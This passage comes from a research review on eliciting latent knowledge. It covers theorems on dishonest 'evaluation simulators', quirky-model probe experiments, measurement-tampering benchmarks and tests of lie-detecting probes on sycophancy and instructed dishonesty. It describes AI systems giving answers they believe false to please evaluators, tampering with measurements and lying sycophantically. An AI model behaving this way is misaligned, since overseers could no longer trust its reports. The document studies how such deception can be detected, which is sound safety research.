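Friedl and colleagues therefore add an evaluator, $E$, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer an *evaluation simulator*. This term generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

Their main example is an AI that judges whether computer code is correct, trained on labels from a human engineer. Suppose the engineer tends to overlook one type of bug. The mistake is *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

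$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid o) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid o) .$$

According to Theorem 5.1, if this happens anywhere in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The agent earns its reward by matching the engineer, so the best policy is to predict the engineer's verdict. But a capable agent also has an accurate model of the code, so it gives an answer that it considers false. If the engineer approves 90% of programs with this bug, the answer "correct" earns a reward nine times in ten and "incorrect" only once in ten. If the engineer instead mislabelled a random 10% of all programs, the true answer would still earn a reward 90% of the time and honesty would remain the best policy. (These percentages are invented.)

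The theorem covers every robustly capable agent because, by definition, such an agent gets the best possible reward under every training distribution, so even a rare bug matters. In practice, training rarely reaches an exact optimum, so a real model might ignore a few systematic mistakes and remain honest.

### Perfect labels and no guarantee

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer is right in every circumstance that the training covers, a set called $\mathcal{S}$, but would be wrong in some circumstance $\sigma$ outside it, such as code that an attacker has written with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$, meaning that for all the developers know, it may output any of them. Under these assumptions, the method may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

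The proof compares two goals, one that rewards the truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator:

$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = Y, \qquad \tilde{U} = 1 \text{ if } D = E .$$

The engineer is always right in $\mathcal{S}$, so the same answers achieve both goals there. An agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method provides no grounds for rejecting it. Given the attacker's code, the agent answers "correct", as the engineer would, even if its own model of the code includes the bug. Friedl and colleagues classify this as *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues the wrong goal.

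### How much does the theorem rule out?

Much of the conclusion follows from the definition of "indifferent". If a method may output any agent that does well in training, and some of those agents are dishonest, it may output a dishonest one. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a guarantee would require something that makes the method favor an honest agent over an equally capable dishonest one. The paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests a considerably stronger result.

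A training method could use the agent's internals to favour one reporter over another. In the formal setting, an agent is only a rule that assigns a way of answering to each set of circumstances, so it has no size, speed or activations. A method that penalises a reporter's size or computing time can treat two equally capable reporters differently, so it isn't indifferent and Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply to it. The case against such penalties still depends on the individual counterexamples. Friedl and colleagues suggest using tools that examine a model's internals to provide feedback during training.

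A known bias in the learning process could also be enough. Gradient descent favours some of the networks that fit the labels over others. It may strongly favour those that are easy to reach from its starting point, and these may be translators. If researchers could show this, the theorem wouldn't apply, even if the reward depended only on answers. According to the paper's abstract, the result covers every feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour, but the formal statement is narrower because it also requires indifference.

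Like the counterexamples, the theorem gives no probabilities, so a method that produced an honest reporter in 999 of 1,000 runs would be consistent with it.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This excludes ontology mismatch, the problem Christiano and colleagues concentrate on. The assumption hardly weakens Theorem 5.2, which shows that training can go wrong even when everyone shares the same concepts. It limits Theorem 4.1 much more, because if an agent's model has no variable for "the diamond", the agent has no most likely value to report and the definition of honesty no longer applies.

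The definition also requires only a single best guess. An agent that gives the diamond a 51% chance of being safe counts as honest if it answers "safe", even though the owner would probably want to know about the 49% chance that it isn't.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, aim for a low probability of failure instead of certainty. They propose a system that learns from text rewritten to separate "the author wrote that X" from "X is true". It estimates how likely each statement is, and its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Asking about "X is true" should then reveal what the system considers likely, while asking about "the author wrote that X" would reveal only what a person would say. Under their assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor satisfies

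$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, they group possible predictors by how well they do in training and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If one predictor in ten million were dangerous and training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in ten thousand. (These numbers are also invented.)

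Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together, and few predictors would make them by accident. The human simulator is a hard case for this argument because the single rule "say what people would believe" produces many errors that fit together. Their main protection against it is the rewritten text, but they give only requirements for the rewriting, not a finished algorithm. They also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, so their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

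## Do reporters trained on easy cases work on hard cases and on wrong answers?

No theorem guarantees that a reporter will be honest, so researchers must build reporters and test them. The most direct test uses Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. Their best probe recovered most of the truth from prompts that named Bob, even on questions harder than any in its training data.

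### Twelve datasets and Bob's mistakes

Mallen and colleagues made their 96 quirky models by fine-tuning eight models separately on each of 12 datasets. The eight were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Five datasets cover arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, and addition modulo 113. The other seven ask about cities, books and short texts.

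| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | A question counts as harder if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? | the city is smaller |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | the city is smaller |
| Population | Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | the city is smaller |
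| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the first name right? | the book has fewer ratings online |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to the science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? | Pythia models predict the answer badly |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | Pythia models predict the answer badly |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a negation? | Pythia models predict the answer badly |

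Bob's rules imitate plausible mistakes, and he is often right. If he had reversed every correct answer, anyone could have recovered the truth by reversing his answers.

### Moving a probe from Alice to Bob

The experiments train probes on one group of prompts and test them on another, with up to 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

| Trained on | Tested on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's prompts | Bob's prompts | Does the probe follow the truth or the model's output? |
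| Bob's prompts, with his answers as labels | Alice's prompts | Does the same pattern hold in reverse? |
| Alice's easy questions | Alice's hard questions | How much does difficulty matter by itself? |
| Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | Does the probe survive both changes together? |
| All questions, without labels | Bob's hard questions | Do label-free methods gain from seeing the hard cases? |

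Mallen and colleagues considered several ways a model might store what Alice and Bob know. It might represent Alice's knowledge only when her name is in the prompt, so a probe would find nothing useful in Bob's prompts. It might represent both people's answers in every prompt. Or it might always represent the truth and adjust its output to suit Bob.

Middle-layer probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still tracked the truth on Bob's. In the reverse test, probes trained on Bob's answers tended not to follow the model's output on Alice's prompts. This suggests that the activations can hold both the correct answer and the faulty one, and that the labels determine which one a probe finds. Labels that record someone's mistaken belief could therefore produce a probe for that belief.

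To express each result as one number, Mallen and colleagues use the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}} .$$

The ceiling comes from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The floor comes from a probe trained with Bob's labels on Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. A PGR of 0 means that the new probe predicts the truth no better than the floor probe, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well on Bob's prompts as the ceiling probe does on Alice's.

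For hard questions, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} = \frac{0.26}{0.34} \approx 0.76 .$$

The published figure is 75%, and the small difference comes from rounding. The 75% is a share of the gap, not the probe's accuracy.

| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
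|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference-in-means | 76% | 69% |
| LDA | 73% | 60% |
| CCS, without labels | 66% | 54% |
| CRC, without labels | 66% | 54% |

CCS and CRC look for a direction on which the two halves of a contrast pair take opposite values. They need no labels, so they can be trained on every question, including Bob's hard ones. When they were, their PGR on Bob's hard questions fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for CRC. Both methods did better when trained only on Alice's easy questions, so using the extra unlabelled data didn't help.

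The averages combine very different results. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere and sentiment questions, 49% on subtraction and 40% on SciQ. On capitals its PGR was −103%, although its AUROC of about 0.85 was only slightly below the floor of 0.89. The models had barely learned Bob's rule for capitals, so the ceiling was only 0.93, and dividing by such a narrow gap turned a small shortfall into a large negative percentage. To limit this problem, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs before calculating the ratio.

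### Where the missing quarter goes

A PGR of 75% could mean that some information about the truth is missing from the activations in Bob's prompts. To check, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels. It scored 0.862 on his hard questions, against 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's, which is a PGR of 98.4%. Given correct labels for Bob's prompts, the truth is almost as easy to read there as in Alice's. The loss comes from the transfer, because a direction that fits Alice's easy questions is not quite the best one for Bob's hard questions.

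This result is more hopeful than if the information were missing, because a better training method might close the gap. It also means a few trustworthy labels from the difficult setting could be very valuable, though they are the hardest to get.

The finetuning method used to make a model quirky also affected the result. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA lowered the PGR from 76% to 69% for logistic regression on contrast pairs, and from 68% to 57% for difference-in-means. These averages leave out the largest Pythia model. Varied prompt wording mainly hurt the methods that don't use labels. On Mistral 7B, CCS dropped from 67% to −1% when the prompts used a mixture of templates instead of one, while ordinary logistic regression rose from 63% to 70%. PGR also tended to be higher for more capable base models, although all the models compared were small.

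Mallen and colleagues doubt that every kind of knowledge persists across prompts in this way. Their fine-tuning taught each model about only two characters, which didn't have to share space with many others. They consider it implausible that a language model represents Jennifer Aniston's knowledge when it processes most texts.

### Detecting that something is wrong

A reporter could also leave the question unanswered and only warn that the model's output may be unreliable. Mallen and colleagues built such an *anomaly detector* from their probes. For each prompt they collected the probe scores from all layers into one list, $x$. They calculated the average list, $\mu$, and the covariance, $\Sigma$, on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new prompt was from normal:

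$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)} .$$

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in directions where the scores rarely vary. The detector's training data included none of Bob's prompts, yet the best versions distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

Later work weakened this result. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) pointed out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained the name Bob, so a detector could do well just by flagging unfamiliar names. They replaced the names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, fitted detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on prompts with 12 other names from each group.

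On Mistral 7B, a detector based on this distance did no better with the extra names on any dataset except modular addition, and often did much worse. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors still scored close to 1 on the arithmetic datasets. But on the population and sentiment questions, where Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups, the best detector scored only 0.58 on population and 0.74 on sentiment. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

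The names are less of a problem for the probe results. When a probe is trained only on Alice's prompts, every example contains the same name, so the name can't help separate true statements from false ones.

### When the measurements are wrong

A person who could do the sum or look up the city would spot Bob's mistakes, so a human simulator could also pass these tests. Detecting a human simulator requires cases where the evidence would mislead an observer.

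Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets of this kind. Each case has several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome and a hidden label for whether the outcome occurred. In *trusted* cases, the measurements always match the truth. In *untrusted* cases, someone or something may have tampered with them. When all the measurements are positive, the case is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't. The score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

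One dataset recreates the diamond-in-the-vault scenario in short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run code that may change it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector's code has already rigged the other two measurements.

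| Dataset | Question | Trusted cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | programs made only from simple actions | several methods beat the baselines |
| Stories | Did the AI in the story earn its target profit? | simple stories from a narrow set of prompts | the best method was useful but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a given condition? | conditions kept separate from the untrusted ones | the best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
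| Functions | Is this program correct? | programs of at most four lines | no method clearly beat the baselines |

All the methods start with a language model that can predict the measurements, including the faked ones. A probe trained on the trusted cases can learn either the truth or the measurements. On the stories dataset, these probes scored clearly below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. This is direct evidence that a probe can learn the wrong thing from correct labels.

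The most successful method overall, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses failed tampering attempts. If two measurements are positive and one is negative, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to separate such cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases where all the measurements were positive. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a companion post, explains that an AI that hacks one of two cameras leaves contradictory footage, while an honest plan that goes badly usually just produces negative measurements. A probe might therefore learn from failed tampering what successful tampering looks like inside the model.

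On the diamond dataset, this probe scored 0.93. Another probe, trained to separate trusted from untrusted cases with all-positive measurements on the theory that tampered cases look stranger than honest ones, scored 0.91. *Exclusion fine-tuning*, which leaves untrusted all-positive cases out of the training for the overall verdict, scored 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe four techniques as close to a probe trained on the true labels in one part of the paper, but in another they deny that any of the four comes close.

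They also found that their best method, the probe, failed on a variant of the stories that included a statement about whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. They suspect that the probe had learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had occurred. Such a probe would be very close to a human simulator, and it appeared once the model had an easily readable representation of what the auditor would conclude. Training the whole model to predict evidence of tampering, instead of adding a probe to the measurement predictor, brought some versions back to between 0.90 and 0.95.

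The functions dataset is the closest to a problem software developers already have, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. The methods also did worst on this dataset. The model could barely predict its measurements, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests, so the model's internal state may have held little useful information about whether the program was correct. None of the four datasets involved an AI that was trying to avoid detection.

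### Easy training data for hard questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) also studied the move from easy to hard questions, but without any tampering or wrong answers, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used school and college science questions, grade-school maths problems and trivia that combines several facts. They ranked difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps.

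They trained on easy or hard questions, always tested on hard ones, and compared both results with the model's performance without any examples:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}} .$$

Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without examples, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions recovers 8 of the 10 points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%. With ten or fewer easy worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain from hard examples across the human measures of difficulty.

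The finding broadly held with other training methods, including linear probes on a frozen model. For these, Hase and colleagues scored an activation for each possible answer and chose the answer with the highest score. They could train on only 160 questions because they needed to leave enough hard ones for testing. Since so few examples were enough, training seems to have mostly drawn out knowledge the model already had. Hase and colleagues propose that the model may represent truthfulness in a way that doesn't depend on how hard the question is.

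Easy questions can even be better training data than hard ones, because people make fewer mistakes labeling them. In one test with linear probes, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data gave better results on hard questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The benefit of easy data shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

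A larger study reached a less optimistic conclusion. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how hard questions are for models instead of people. They collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta$ for each question, so that

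$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}} .$$

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, using a scale on which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when a question's difficulty equals its ability, and about an 88% chance when its ability is 2 units higher. They fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range onward. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse.

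The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Kordi and colleagues updated every weight of models that had already learned to follow instructions, which can damage existing skills. Training a probe avoids this risk because it doesn't change the model. They also measured improvement over the model before this training, while Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of training on hard data could be gained by training on easy data instead. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Kordi's team found almost no gain from training at any difficulty level, so we can learn little from that result about whether easy labels are worse than hard ones. Their study does show that we can't assume success across a small difference in difficulty will continue across a large one.

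The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler cases from its planning tasks. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on harder cases, and a reinforcement-learning method did best. But transfer was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, so these models had more trouble with a change in how a task was presented than with an increase in its difficulty.

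### Labels that contain errors

So far the labels for easy questions have been correct. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a stronger model trains on a weaker model's labels, including the mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI that knows more than they do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the experiment, and PGR is based on its measure of success. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the strong student avoided some of its teacher's mistakes without seeing the correct answers, but copied others. It did better if it had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task, perhaps because this made the relevant concept easier to find than the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived bounds on the student's error that depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and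 on what the training rewards. According to its analysis, a student trained for too long will fit its teacher's mistakes.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, tries to prevent this by telling the model how good each piece of feedback is. In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing with the user. A label in the prompt described $s$, the evaluator's "suggestibility", which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At test time, the label described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, which the model had never seen in training.

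| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct labels combine six training runs that learned to adjust to the evaluator with three that remained about as agreeable as the original model.

This is a fairly easy test. Whenever $s$ was below 1, the truthful answer scored higher than the flattering one, so training had already favoured truthful answers with strict evaluators, and the model only had to continue the trend. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, truthful and flattering answers also scored the same on average, which would explain why training without labels changed so little. A mistake that every evaluator in the training data makes would be a much harder test.

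In the other experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles with four different slants, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. An AI grader rated 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model scored 82.0%, although it refused more often, so the labels undid only part of the harm from the slanted articles. This result is tentative because the grader came from the same family of models as the AI that wrote the articles.

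### What counts as a hard question

All these experiments depend on how someone defines "hard", and a poor definition can give all or nearly all the easy cases the same answer. One of the datasets that Mallen and colleagues built contains questions about whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and for the easiest quarter, the large cities, the answer is always yes. A probe can't learn to separate two classes from examples of one, so they left this dataset out of the easy-to-hard results. When Johnston and colleagues rebuilt the data, they found almost the same problem in SciQ, where over 99% of the easy cases were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. The probes also transferred poorly on SciQ, perhaps partly because of this imbalance.

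Different measures of difficulty are also inconsistent. City size barely predicted how well the quirky models did. Hase and colleagues found only low correlations among their seven measures, and Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures had little or no relation to difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for models on one set of maths problems, but on several other benchmarks questions with longer answers were slightly easier.

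Reporters matter most for questions that a model can answer and people can't. Questions that are hard for models are a poor substitute, because a probe may fail on them just from the model not knowing the answer. PGR partly corrects for this by comparing the probe with a ceiling for the same hard questions. Questions that are hard for people are a better substitute, but researchers can score only those that somebody has already answered. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions, with answers, in their original training data.

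The quirky models had a further advantage because their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to Alice's hard questions as well as her easy ones, which may have strengthened a representation of truth that covers both. People can't train a model this way on questions they can't answer. Mallen and colleagues also describe a model that never tracks the truth but uses some other rule that gives correct answers wherever people can check. Its answers to easy questions would all be right, as Alice's are, so a probe trained on them could learn that rule and apply it to hard questions. No name in the prompt would show when the rule gives wrong answers.

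## Does a truth probe carry over to other subjects and other kinds of falsehood?

A probe trained on simple statements about cities usually works on other simple facts. It often fails when a statement takes several steps to check, when the prompt changes, or when a model gives a false answer to please someone. Adding the missing kind of case to the training data usually fixes this, but researchers can add only the kinds of falsehood they have thought of.

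### From one subject to the next

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network on activations from five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer of Llama 2 7B, accuracy averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true.

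The classifiers did worse on sentences that a model had written itself. OPT 6.7B, an older model from Meta, wrote 245 statements, and three people checked them. Classifiers trained on all six subjects had an accuracy of about 56% to 64%, depending on the layer, and they labeled too many sentences true. Raising the threshold for labeling a sentence true increased the best classifier's accuracy to 71%.

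Marks and Tegmark showed that linear probes could also transfer between subjects and between some sentence structures, though one structure was harder than it first appeared.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and then negated some of the test sentences. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, yet five of the six probes trained without negations scored below 50% on them. These are the accuracies on scientific facts:

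| Layer (of 60) | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The training data for the last column also included the scientific facts in their original form and 550 negated sentences about companies. The negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training set, which may be why they helped so little.

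Azaria and Mitchell's examples could not have revealed the problem, because both negated sentences were false. Their classifier correctly rejected "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", but a classifier that rejected every negated sentence would have done the same.

A score of 37% means that the probe tends to get negated sentences backwards. Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this happens because activations separate true from false along two directions. One gives the right answer for any sentence, while the other gives the right answer for affirmative sentences and the wrong one for negated sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) summarise and test this explanation in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

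For sentences about cities, the second direction has a simple interpretation: it records whether the sentence pairs a city with its own country, whatever else the sentence says. Suppose the truth signal has a strength of 1 and the pairing signal a strength of 2. (These strengths are invented.)

| Statement | In fact | Truth signal | Pairing signal | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 1 | 2 | 10 |
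| Paris is in Germany | false | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Paris is not in Germany | true | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Paris is not in France | false | −1 | 2 | 6 |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the two affirmative sentences has weights of (2, 4), which produce the scores in the last column. It classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. More generally, if the truth signal has strength $g$ and the pairing signal has strength $k$, the probe gives a true negated sentence the score

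$$s = 2\,(g^2 - k^2) .$$

The probe therefore labels negated sentences correctly if the truth signal is stronger and reverses their labels if the pairing signal is stronger. Training on affirmative sentences can't separate the two signals because they always match in those sentences.

Poulis and colleagues measured both signals at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the pairing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the pairing direction. Consistent with this, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated sentences between layers 4 and 10, but transferred well in the middle layers. On affirmative sentences, the probes were almost perfect from layer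 4 onwards, so a researcher who tested only affirmative sentences would have had no reason to avoid the early layers.

Depth can't be the whole explanation, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which compares models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, suggests that the outcome depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found strong transfer across negation and other simple logical changes, but weaker transfer to exam and trivia questions. Levinstein and Herrmann's result may therefore be partly due to their use of an older model.

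### Steps and prompts

To find out where transfer stops, Poulis and colleagues wrote tasks that need different numbers of steps. The factual tasks range from single sentences about cities to claims about how many cities on a list are in a particular country. The arithmetic tasks have one, two or three operations.

Changing the subject mattered surprisingly little. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on single, negated and paired statements about cities. But it did much worse on arithmetic with two operations, and worse again with three. Transfer was also limited on the factual tasks. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Performance fell as soon as the list had three cities, where the task requires counting rather than checking the cities one at a time.

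Some of these failures may have causes other than poor transfer. A probe trained and tested on three-step arithmetic scored 0.59 under one of the prompts, so there may have been almost nothing for any probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the questions itself, and their harder statements were also longer. The 0.57 on lists of five is better evidence of failed transfer, because a probe trained on that task found a usable signal.

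The prompt also affected how well probes transferred. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the simple factual tasks, the two prompts gave probe directions almost at right angles, and some probes trained on bare statements did much worse with the question added. But when both training and testing included the question, probes often transferred better between tasks. For example, probes trained on one-step arithmetic now transferred perfectly to the simple factual tasks.

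Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question eliminated most of the change in direction, possibly because the model is preparing a yes or no after "Answer:". A probe at that position may therefore detect the upcoming answer rather than a judgement stored with the statement.

### Labels that block shortcuts

A probe may also fail on new questions because its training data contained a shortcut, such as a difference in length between correct and wrong answers. Bhandari and colleagues tested whether their balanced labels improve transfer by blocking such shortcuts. With these labels, a probe judges an added "True" or "False".

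They trained small non-linear networks on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them without further training on two other datasets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things. For comparison, they trained similar networks in the usual way, to predict directly whether an answer was correct.

| Model | Test questions | AUROC, balanced labels | AUROC, usual labels |
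|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

On Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the usual labels did better on familiar questions and worse on new ones, as one would expect if those labels let the probe learn shortcuts. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, since probes trained on the balanced labels also did better on TriviaQA. The balanced probes also read the activation at a different position, at the added word rather than the end of the answer, which could account for some of the improvement.

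The networks also beat linear probes in five of the six tests on new datasets. Correctness could take up more than one direction, or the networks could do better because of how the label is defined. It depends on the combination of two facts, whether the answer is correct and whether the added word is "True", and a non-linear network can combine them itself. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell which explanation is right. The same difficulty arises with black and white discs in Othello.

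In another test on Gemma, they retrained the network on only the directions along which the TriviaQA activations varied most. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, the network kept 95% of its above-chance performance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, it did no better than chance on PopQA. The information that helped with obscure subjects therefore lay in directions that seemed almost unnecessary for more familiar questions.

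All three models were small. Even the best transfer score was below 0.75, far lower than the near-perfect scores on template sentences, perhaps because small models often lack information about whether their own trivia answers are right.

### Sycophancy and a dishonest persona

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across a much wider range on Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote true and false statements of four kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, and facts within fiction ("Peter Pan can fly"). They adapted a fifth set, of judgements about whether an action was wrong, from an existing dataset, and also built two sets of lies.

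For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and maths questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lie from the honest answer.

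For *expectation-inverted lying*, Ying and colleagues told the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user expects falsehoods in this setting, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
| Any of the five basic kinds | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
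| Sycophantic lying | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five basic kinds | about 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | high on all of them |

The probe's failure on sycophantic lying could mean that it misses these lies or that the answers are wrongly labelled as lies. A model that hears a different answer from someone with a doctorate in the subject has some reason to change its mind, and an answer it now accepts isn't a lie. Llama changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and did so less often when it had been confident or correct. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated the test only on questions the model had first answered correctly, and got much the same result. This makes honest changes of mind a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

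The score of about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying suggests that the instruction disrupted the signal itself. A probe that tracked literal truth would get these labels almost exactly backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked whether the model was doing as the user expected would score near 1. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Long and colleagues that suggests one reason for the disruption. When researchers explicitly told models to deceive, probes followed the output the models had been told to give instead of the truth.

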